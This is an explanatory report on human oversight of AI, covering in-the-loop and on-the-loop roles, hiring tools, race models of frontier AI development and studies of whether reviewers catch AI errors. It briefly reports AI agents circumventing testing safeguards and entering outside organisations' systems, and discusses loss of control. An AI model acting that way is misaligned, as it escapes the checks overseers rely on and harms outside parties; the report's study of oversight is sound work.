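# Human oversight of AI: whether it can be required everywhere, and what it costs in speed

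## What does human oversight mean, and what would make it universal?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence consists of the arrangements that let people follow what an AI system does, correct it and stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, which face strict obligations because of how they are used, for instance in hiring, credit or medical devices. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) endorses it for governments worldwide. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and to intervene when they see a risk. Under this definition, their work succeeds if harm becomes rarer and less severe.

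The phrase "human in the loop" is older than today's AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where a person has to prevent accidents, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's feedback helps to train the model. Some of the disagreement about whether oversight works, or how much it slows things down, comes from people having different roles in mind.

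### A tool that ranks job applicants

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters look for candidates in a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023 an algorithm has shown them a list of recommended candidates for each vacancy before they begin to search. A recruiter can go through the list or skip it and search by hand. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled this way over 27 months (Kaya works at Jobindex). On average the recruiter views about 106 CVs per vacancy, clicks on 24 and contacts 23. No candidate gets a message until a recruiter has picked them, so Kaya and Bogers describe the recruiter as a human in the loop, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it.

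If Jobindex instead let the algorithm write to the top 23 candidates by itself, while a recruiter followed the messages on a screen with a stop button, the recruiter would be a human on the loop. This means someone who watches a system act by itself and can step in.

Neither arrangement covers how the algorithm was developed and chosen. Jobindex trained it on feedback from earlier candidates and chose it after several rounds of offline tests and live comparisons between versions. If the results had been poor, the company could have decided not to use it. This is oversight of development, in which people, rather than AI systems, decide whether and how to train a model, test it, use it inside the company and release it. For a ranking algorithm, this is ordinary product management. It matters much more for frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, because a mistake made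 in training or testing can reach every product that others build on the model.

### The gate and the switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test to distinguish a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop". The test is whether the process would still produce a decision if the person were removed. If it would not, the person is in the loop. If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed the decision, the person is on the loop. Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch.

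The test adds a distinction that an older scale of automation lacks. At level five of that scale, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind. If the reviewer falls asleep, the work stops at level five, while at level six everything goes through.

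From this Baum and Laux conclude, contrary to common usage, that human oversight proper is the role of the person who can intervene, not of the person whose approval each decision requires. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is a necessary step in every decision but isn't overseeing the system. They define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared for the role and can consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They therefore think that Article 14 of the AI Act, which demands effective oversight, may protect people better than Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and, as worded, depends only on whether a human took part. One person can hold both roles, but the roles conflict. A recruiter, for example, may have to keep applications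 moving through the same process she is supposed to check.

The test is clear, but its answer depends on what counts as "the process". If the process is contacting candidates, the Jobindex recruiter is a gate. If it is deciding who appears at the top of the recommended list, the algorithm does that alone, and no one may ever see a good candidate ranked far down. Baum and Laux accept this dependence. They give the example of a car that asks permission to change lanes but picks its route without asking, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for route choice.

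In hiring, a lot of money depends on where that boundary lies. Workday, a large American supplier of recruiting software, says its AI tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". A federal judge nonetheless let claims go forward that the software weeded out applicants unlawfully, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools merely supported decisions, but the evidence pointed to decisions with no meaningful human involvement, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The employers had volunteered, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* stresses that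 the exercise was not an audit, so the findings do not give a rate for the whole economy. They do show how easily a firm can believe it has a human in the loop when it has none. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, treats having a human in the loop as weak evidence unless the humans have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

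A person on the loop does not have to watch the system live. Baum and Laux also count someone who reviews logs afterwards and changes how the system will behave, and someone who sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. For example, a person can adjust the sensitivity of an emergency braking system, even though no driver can interrupt it in the moment. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) examined delayed oversight by tutors, who read records of students' conversations with an AI and commented on the AI's answers. The paper predicts that such work will become more common because it scales better.

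Gaube and colleagues spread these tasks over several people. In their example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcript errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager gets a warning about a bad transcript and can disregard that applicant's score. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants and can stop the tool. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment. The division makes sense because a manager who sees one applicant at a time would be unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds.

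Each position has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest form of oversight but also the slowest, and one that decays into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Monitoring the system instead is more efficient but relies on vigilance that fades. A more distant role, in which people set objectives and review overall results, scales well but catches harm to individuals late. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a long series of steps, can stop and ask before each one, though it then won't save its user much time. The same work therefore goes a little too far in calling approval of each action "impossible by construction" for agents.

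### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a different distinction, between control and oversight. They define control as operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. They call the two together "supervision".

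Jobindex's search page hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, which is a form of control. A yearly check on whether recruiters contacted fewer women than men would be oversight, as would a right for rejected applicants to appeal to a person. The check alone prevents nothing. Someone who finds a skew has to be able to change the algorithm or switch it off, which is why Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs control as well.

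Their distinction also shows where each approach fails. Oversight after the fact works tolerably for bank fraud, because the bank can often reverse the payment, but it works poorly for harm that nobody can undo. Live human monitoring fails when the system is too fast, as with fuel injection in a car engine, where engineers have to set the limits beforehand. It also fails when the person watching cannot tell a good output from a bad one. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that changes code in a complex program. People can test the changes, but watching the model make them achieves little, because even the program's developers often cannot foresee the effects.

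The two sets of terms only partly match. Manheim and Homewood class the human in the loop as a form of control, and Baum and Laux deny that such a person is, as such, an overseer. But they describe someone who watches live and can intervene differently: Baum and Laux call this the classic human on the loop, while Manheim and Homewood call it "active" oversight, which needs control to achieve anything. Regulators often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, and the broad meaning of human oversight, people's ability to follow, correct and stop a system, covers both. More usefully, Manheim and Homewood argue that whoever builds or uses a system should name the risk, name the method of supervision, and show that the method is enough for that risk, which requires more than stating that there is a human in the loop.

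### Overseeing a system and overseeing its maker

When the ICO questioned employers, it was a public authority supervising organisations that were themselves supposed to supervise their software. It was not checking anybody's ranking. UNESCO includes both kinds of supervision under oversight, calling them "individual human oversight" and "inclusive public oversight". Either can exist without the other, since a government might license and inspect a company whose products run with nobody watching, and a company that answers to no regulator might have staff read every output.

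The debate about frontier AI is mostly about public oversight. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites AI systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards. A test that the state requires before release oversees the company and, through it, development, but doesn't put a person in or on the loop once the model is running.

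### Three senses of "universal"

A requirement for human oversight could be universal in the sense that it applies in every jurisdiction, meaning every country, state or bloc that makes and enforces its own rules. It could also be universal in the sense that it covers every AI system, from spam filters to frontier models. Or it could be uniform, demanding the same level of oversight from every developer and user.

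UNESCO's recommendation comes close to being universal in the places and kinds of AI it covers. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, though the United States was not a member at the time. It covers AI systems from initial research to disassembly, and its text describes it as a "universal framework". But states apply it "on a voluntary basis" and choose their own measures, so a state with a strict licensing law and a state with a page of guidance can both claim to be applying it. The text also allows people to cede control to AI "in limited contexts", though generally not over life-and-death decisions.

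The AI Act is binding and sets the same rules across the EU, but its human oversight requirement, Article 14, applies only to high-risk systems on the EU market. The September call is limited to 21 countries and to frontier models, but the testing it asks for would be compulsory.

Countries with equally strong oversight rules can also easily diverge. Britain kept the EU's data protection rules when it left the bloc and then loosened them. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) explains that an Act of 2025 made it easier for firms to make decisions without human involvement, so the same ranking tool is now subject to different rules in London and Copenhagen. A law's reach can also grow without any new agreement. In the Workday case, the judge held that California's discrimination law could apply to the screening of people outside California for jobs in other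 states and countries, because the company allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters.

The more kinds of AI an oversight requirement covers, the weaker it has to be. Nobody can approve each pulse of a fuel injector, so a single standard for all AI would come down to limits set in advance. A requirement that a person approve each decision could not cover every system. Nor would every system necessarily need it. Manheim and Homewood give a text adventure game as a case where supervision is arguably unnecessary.

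### Three senses of speed

When people complain that oversight slows AI down, they may mean that each piece of work takes longer. In hiring, this is the time to fill a vacancy, which Gaube and colleagues list among the outcomes of the task. A gate delays every case, and cases pile up when reviewers are busy. A switch causes hardly any delay until someone uses it, although the employer still pays the person who watches. If Jobindex let its algorithm write to candidates directly, it would save its recruiters most of their work on each vacancy, but it would lose what that work contributes. Kaya and Bogers found that the algorithm alone produced less gender-balanced lists than recruiters did, and that the two together did best.

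Speed can also mean the time a product takes to reach the market. Oversight adds to that time through tests, documents and approvals before launch. Manheim and Homewood want developers to design supervision at the planning stage, and they note that some researchers want risk management for frontier models in place before training begins.

Speed can also mean the pace at which the most capable models improve each year. Oversight of development affects this pace directly, for instance when a company must finish an assessment before starting a training run.

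Oversight can slow individual tasks, product launches or frontier AI development, and slowing one need not slow the others. A rule that a person must sign every rejection letter lengthens hiring but need not delay the sale of the hiring software. A compulsory test before launch delays the product, which may then run at full speed. A halt to frontier training would leave existing hiring tools as fast as they were. But when a developer uses AI agents for its own research, the minutes a person spends approving an agent's next step lengthen that piece of work, and if there are enough such steps, they slow frontier development too.

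## Why require human oversight everywhere?

A government that wants people to supervise AI can pass a law for its own territory. It needs a further reason to ask every other country to pass the same law, namely a harm it cannot prevent or a benefit it cannot secure alone. Not all of the usual arguments for human oversight provide such a reason.

### Dignity

An applicant rejected by a machine may object, even if the decision was correct, that a program compared her record with other people's and nobody who could understand her circumstances considered them. Those who appeal to human dignity argue that an employer, a court or a welfare office owes her that consideration when the decision matters enough. If this argument is right, the duty holds in every country, because the claim belongs to every person, whatever their citizenship.

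The argument that people deserve a human hearing does not apply to every system, since a spam filter or an engine controller makes no decisions about people. Where it does apply, it requires a person who decides the applicant's case or hears their appeal. A technician who watches a hiring tool's scores for odd patterns may make the tool fairer, but does not give applicants a hearing. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it does not give them one either, and some applicants would prefer a consistent machine to a tired, prejudiced human. These last two points weaken the case for involving a person in every decision, but not the case for a right of appeal, because applicants who trust the machine need not appeal.

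A country can respect dignity on its own, though. Denmark can guarantee its applicants a hearing whatever Brazil does. A worldwide declaration such as UNESCO's gives people a standard to cite, which mainly helps those whose own governments would otherwise ignore them.

### Responsibility

Software cannot pay damages, go to prison or apologise, so when it wrongly refuses someone a loan, the victim needs a person or an organisation to take responsibility. One way to provide this is to name an overseer. Another is a law that makes the company liable for whatever its system does, whether or not a person oversees it. The victim may well prefer that, because a company has more money than a reviewer. Naming an overseer can make things worse if the company gives a reviewer only a few seconds per case and then blames her for errors she had no chance to catch.

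Responsibility by itself is therefore a stronger reason for liability everywhere than for oversight everywhere. But liability stops working when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing AI firms (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), a disaster costs each firm only its future profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses. A company that risks only bankruptcy has too little reason to guard against a harm many times its value, so someone has to check its work in advance.

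### Errors

The simplest reason to require human oversight is that AI makes mistakes that people can correct. The strength of this reason depends on how often the AI and the reviewer are wrong. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches half of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 2% of the 900 correct results, so she corrects 50 decisions and makes 18 new mistakes. Now suppose a better version of the tool gets only 20 wrong. The same reviewer would correct 10 decisions and make about 20 new mistakes, leaving about 10 more applicants with wrong decisions than if she hadn't reviewed them.

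Critics of oversight object that it adds nothing where machines are more reliable than people. The objection is sound against case-by-case approval if real reviewers perform like this one, which experiments would have to test. But a good average can hide the failures that matter most. If an update breaks a tool that thousands of employers use, the tool will make the same mistake in all their offices at once. A person who can stop it is worth having, even if she would do worse than the tool on an ordinary day. This is a much stronger reason for having someone on the loop, who can switch the tool off, than for having someone in the loop, who approves each case.

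The reliability of an AI tool also varies from place to place. A tool trained on Danish CVs may work well in Copenhagen and badly in Nairobi, so a country that imports its AI may need closer oversight than the country that made it. Requiring the same level of oversight in both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

### Harm that crosses borders

A bad hiring tool in Denmark mostly harms people who apply for jobs there, but with some other technologies, an accident in one country can hurt people in every country. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) mentions the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, whose virus probably came from a research laboratory, judging by its genetic sequence. The people who caught it abroad had no say in that laboratory's safety rules.

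AI can also do harm at a distance. In 2026, AI agents undergoing security tests got into the real computer systems of outside organisations. A more serious worry is loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against people's wishes and nobody can correct or stop it. If that happened on a large scale, a system developed in California could harm people in Nepal.

The risk of cross-border harm gives a country reason to care about some, but not all, of the rules in other countries. Nepal has a stake in how Californian companies train and test frontier models, but California has no comparable stake in whether a Nepalese bank has a person review its loans. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, directed his September 2026 call for common limits at the governments that host AI companies and those in the companies' supply chains, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red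 lines’ as nations compete* (2026). The argument from cross-border harm supports oversight of development wherever someone could build a dangerous system. Few countries meet that description today, but more would if training became cheaper or developers moved.

### The cost of being careful alone

A careful developer may have people examine each model before the next training run, but a rival that doesn't wait may overtake it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support pausing, provided that all his rivals stopped as well. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but thought it would be very hard to get an enforceable agreement.

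*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Two teams are each trying to build a powerful AI first, and the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its s, so more safety means a lower score, and the team with the higher score wins the race. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise ends in disaster.

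Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values the other team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much it minds the other team winning. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Now let both teams know each other's capabilities, and let the leader choose some level s. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win, the follower has to make up the gap D by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below s − D. Its payoff is then about s − D, the probability that its project succeeds. Overtaking pays if

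s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to D/e without being overtaken by the follower. Choosing a lower level would add to the risk of disaster and gain nothing, because the leader would have won anyway. So it chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu and colleagues recover it as a limiting case of their own model. They add that the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's.

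With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the risk is 60%. More competitors raise the risk because the two best teams are then likely to be closer in capability. If e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the paper's formula gives an average risk of 70% with two teams and 85% with five.

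### A common minimum, and the reason to cheat

We can use the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues to work out what a legal minimum would do, although they do not analyse one. Suppose a rule requires both teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.8. Both give up the same amount of capability, so the leader stays 0.2 ahead and still wins, and the risk of disaster drops to 20%. The leader loses nothing by being careful, because its rival has to be careful too. If the leader could be sure that its rival would comply, it could raise its own safety almost to 1 and still finish first.

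The follower's position is different. With the leader at 0.8, the follower can win by secretly cutting its own safety to just below 0.6.

| With D = 0.2 | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety without a rule | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Leader's payoff without a rule | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Leader's payoff if both keep to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Follower's payoff without a rule | 0 | 0.2 |
| Follower's payoff if both keep to 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
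| Follower's payoff if it alone cheats | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

At e = 0.5 the follower prefers the rule to an open race, but prefers cheating to both. At e = 1 the follower gains nothing from the rule. The problem would remain with other numbers, because the follower gains by overtaking whenever the leader's safety is above D/e, and a minimum changes the leader's behaviour only if it is above D/e. Any minimum that changes the leader's behaviour therefore gives the follower a reason to cheat.

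If the leader notices, it can win again by going slightly below 0.8. The follower then cuts further, and the two gradually return to where they would have been without a rule. To prevent this, the expected penalty for cheating has to exceed the gain. That gain is 0.6 at e = 1 and 0.2 at e = 0.5, where a successful project is worth 1. A penalty is useless unless someone can detect the cheating, so a common minimum depends on each party being able to verify that the others comply.

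In this model, if D is at least as large as e, the leader is already completely careful and needs no rule. The rule has to cover the teams close to the front, wherever they are, and exempting one close rival is enough to undo it, but it does not have to cover organizations outside the race, such as a recruitment agency.

### What the model assumes

These results rest on strong assumptions. The model assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, that the team with the higher score always wins, and that only the winner's precautions affect the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also implies that a disaster hurts every team equally. A company that expected to survive a disaster abroad, or a government that doubted the danger altogether, would weigh the risk differently.

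In the model, safety is also purely a disadvantage to the team that invests in it. That assumption is often wrong for everyday AI. At Jobindex, recruiters and the algorithm together did better than either alone, so a competitor that dropped its recruiters would not obviously have gained an advantage. The assumption is more plausible for frontier development, where a team waiting for an evaluation could have been training its next model. Even there, human oversight is only one of the precautions that s covers. If human checks caught few problems, requiring more of them would slow development without raising s.

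### What later models change

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the model to states and add luck. In their version, the state that is ahead is more likely to win, but not certain to. How much a small lead improves the odds depends on m, which they call decisiveness. In the same example, with e = 1 and both sides' safety at 0.8, the follower has a 23% chance of winning if m = 6. Cutting its safety to 0.5 raises that chance to 65% and its payoff from 0.19 to 0.32. If m = 1, the same cut raises its chance only from 45% to 52%, and its payoff falls from 0.36 to 0.26. When luck largely decides the race, cheating lowers the cheater's payoff, so the minimum can hold without a penalty. The minimum becomes harder to maintain once developers know what works and a little more effort reliably puts them ahead.

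They also consider a race in which the loser's precautions matter too, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests. Each state then cuts its safety further, since it bears the whole burden of its precautions but shares the benefit. This strengthens the case for a rule that covers everyone, not just the likely winner.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead always makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), find that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a bigger gap raises the risk in this model when hostility is strong. If this holds in practice, a rule for the front-runners alone would miss the most dangerous participant, a hostile state far behind.

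Openness about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but so can secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found the risk lowest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. That seems to weigh against making developers disclose anything, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find open information riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high, because rivals who learn that they are close then race harder. Secrecy can lead a country to overestimate its rival. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own, reaching 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4.

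An oversight rule instead requires knowing whether a rival is holding back as it promised. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* addresses this with a model in which two firms continuously adjust their speed. Safety, meaning the state of research and institutions, improves at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms race if this risk is low. If it is high, racing at full speed whatever the other does is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

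In between, both restraint and racing are equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, safety improves at half the firms' top speed. Two evenly matched firms earn 0.40 each, relative to their initial rate of profit, if both move only as fast as safety improves, and 0.345 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead earns 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races, a little less than if it had raced too. Each firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Two profit-seeking firms could hold back without any law, which the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues rules out.

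Restraint gets harder if firms can hide their latest models. In the same example, a firm that secretly races for a year builds up a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for placing outside evaluators inside the companies to report progress before a model's release. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm also doubts whether its rival would ever stop, and if those doubts are strong enough, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Faster detection can backfire because it gives each firm a reason to wait until it has seen the other stop. Both papers model only two firms, so they leave open whether restraint would survive a third competitor that no agreement covers.

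*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) agrees with the older model on the number of competitors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed and less into safety. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

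Greater danger favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) the players keep racing however large the catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting worth so little. Since the models disagree, it would be unwise to rely on fear alone to slow anyone down.

There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned more immediately but raised their risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted less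 unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had made one in the round before. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disaster in the race models affects everyone. Still, the experiment fits the idea that people cut corners because others do, and a rule that applies to everyone addresses that more directly than a warning about danger.

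### Objections to a worldwide rule

Countries differ in what they want people to decide and in what they can afford. A state with few trained auditors cannot carry out the inspections that a rich one can. This is a good reason to let rules on hiring, credit or welfare vary, as UNESCO's recommendation does. It is a weaker objection to a rule for frontier models, since few countries have developers to inspect. Differences in values matter among those few because they raise e, the enmity between rivals. Rivals can share a rule on training runs without agreeing about elections or free speech, but each must consider the other's success clearly better than a disaster. Otherwise, the one that is behind gains nothing from the agreement.

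Poorer countries may lose access to AI. A seller may skip a small market where compliance costs more than the sales bring in, and governments that control leading models or chips could use a safety standard as grounds for withholding them. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides then keep the pact out of self-interest. This sharing could give the laggard the reason to comply that it lacks at e = 1. But only a country that could otherwise join the race has anything to offer in exchange. The rest would depend on the rule itself to guarantee their access.

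A worldwide rule could also lock in a bad standard. If every country required a person to approve each decision, and people came to approve decisions without checking them, no country could try an alternative and show that it worked better. Large companies might favor the standard because they can afford it and new competitors can't. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who expect government intervention mainly to protect established firms. By the reasoning of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a race among fewer firms might be safer, so protecting established firms could reduce risk while raising prices.

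The obvious remedy is to set a minimum result and a review date but leave the method open. Countries could then try different methods and go beyond the minimum. But results are harder to check than methods. An inspector can see whether someone signed a form, but will struggle to establish whether a developer's safety is 0.8 or 0.6.

Finally, some governments and firms put speed first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that a government, most often the American one, should aim above all to reach AGI first, avoid rules that slow its own developers, and try to slow its competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who becomes careful alone may indeed lose. But even a leader who cares only about winning, with e = 1, raises its chance of success from 20% to 80% if a reliable rule holds both sides to 0.8, so it can reasonably refuse the rule only if it doubts that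 the rule would hold.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. An August 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects the comparison with a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Racing to Ruin* gives this some support. In its model, when the danger is high relative to the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if the other stops, and the difficulty is coordinating.

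None of this answers people who want speed because delay postpones cures and other benefits. Answering them requires an estimate of how much harm a given delay does and how much risk it removes. They may not speak for the public, however. The August essay cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, though people could think it was advancing too quickly and still be unwilling to accept the downsides of a slowdown.

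## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

Whether an overseer improves an AI system's results depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of cases that the system gets wrong, h the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the remaining errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she made herself:

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

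Her review helps only if this is less than p, which is true when ph > (1 − p)f, meaning that she corrects more errors than she introduces.

Suppose a human reviewer corrects 60% of an AI system's errors and overturns 2% of its correct outputs. If the system errs in 5% of cases, review lowers the error rate to 3.9%. If it errs in 1% of cases, review raises the error rate to about 2.4%. Review breaks even when the system's error rate is f/(f + h), where f is the share of correct outputs overturned and h is the share of errors corrected. In this example, that is about 3.2%.

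The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but some are often worse than others. At an error rate of 1%, this overseer repairs 0.6 cases in every hundred and spoils about 2. Oversight is still worthwhile if a repaired error matters more than 3.3 times as much as a spoiled case, as it might for a bank that inconveniences a few honest customers to stop one theft. The formula also treats h and f as fixed, but people may check less once a system has been right for a long time.

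### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems tested are old by now. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

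The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results apply to a human in the loop and are weak evidence about someone who only monitors the system and can stop it.

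*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial with a similar outcome. Researchers gave difficult written cases to 50 physicians and let half of the physicians consult GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The table compares that trial with two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
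|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The same researchers ran the first two experiments with the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was wrong 27% of the time in both. People cut the error rate to 10% for birds but raised it to 31% for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. In the diagnosis trial, physicians gained little or nothing from access to a tool that scored 92% by itself. The trial did not establish why, though its researchers suggest that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

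The loss was clearest where people choose among fixed options, as they do with loans and job applicants, which is a problem for laws that rely on a person approving each decision. But none of these comparisons shows how much a person helps when a tool breaks.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Many governments assumed that human oversight would work before anyone had checked. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals and compared the oversight they call for with research on what people do. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress officials' freedom to disagree with the machine, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies call for.

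He cites evidence that people both trust algorithms too much and overrule them in harmful ways. Police in London trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk-score recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. As an exception, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their algorithm's mistakes.

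In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers stop discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided without AI advice. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

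The warning didn't help much. The professionals followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women over men, while those with the biased AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias over nationality.

Yet even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe them as averse to algorithms. A small influence on each choice was enough to change who got hired overall, but someone making only 12 choices is unlikely to notice it in their own decisions.

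The result might be less bad elsewhere, because the study gave the professionals a financial reason to follow the biased AI. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and the biased AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at about 91% against 85%. But employers may well create the same conflict between performance and fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

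*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found both kinds of mistake when it compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers h, while distrust raises f. A campaign against automation bias that made people more suspicious of all AI advice could therefore leave the total number of errors unchanged or increase it.

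### Radiologists and pathologists

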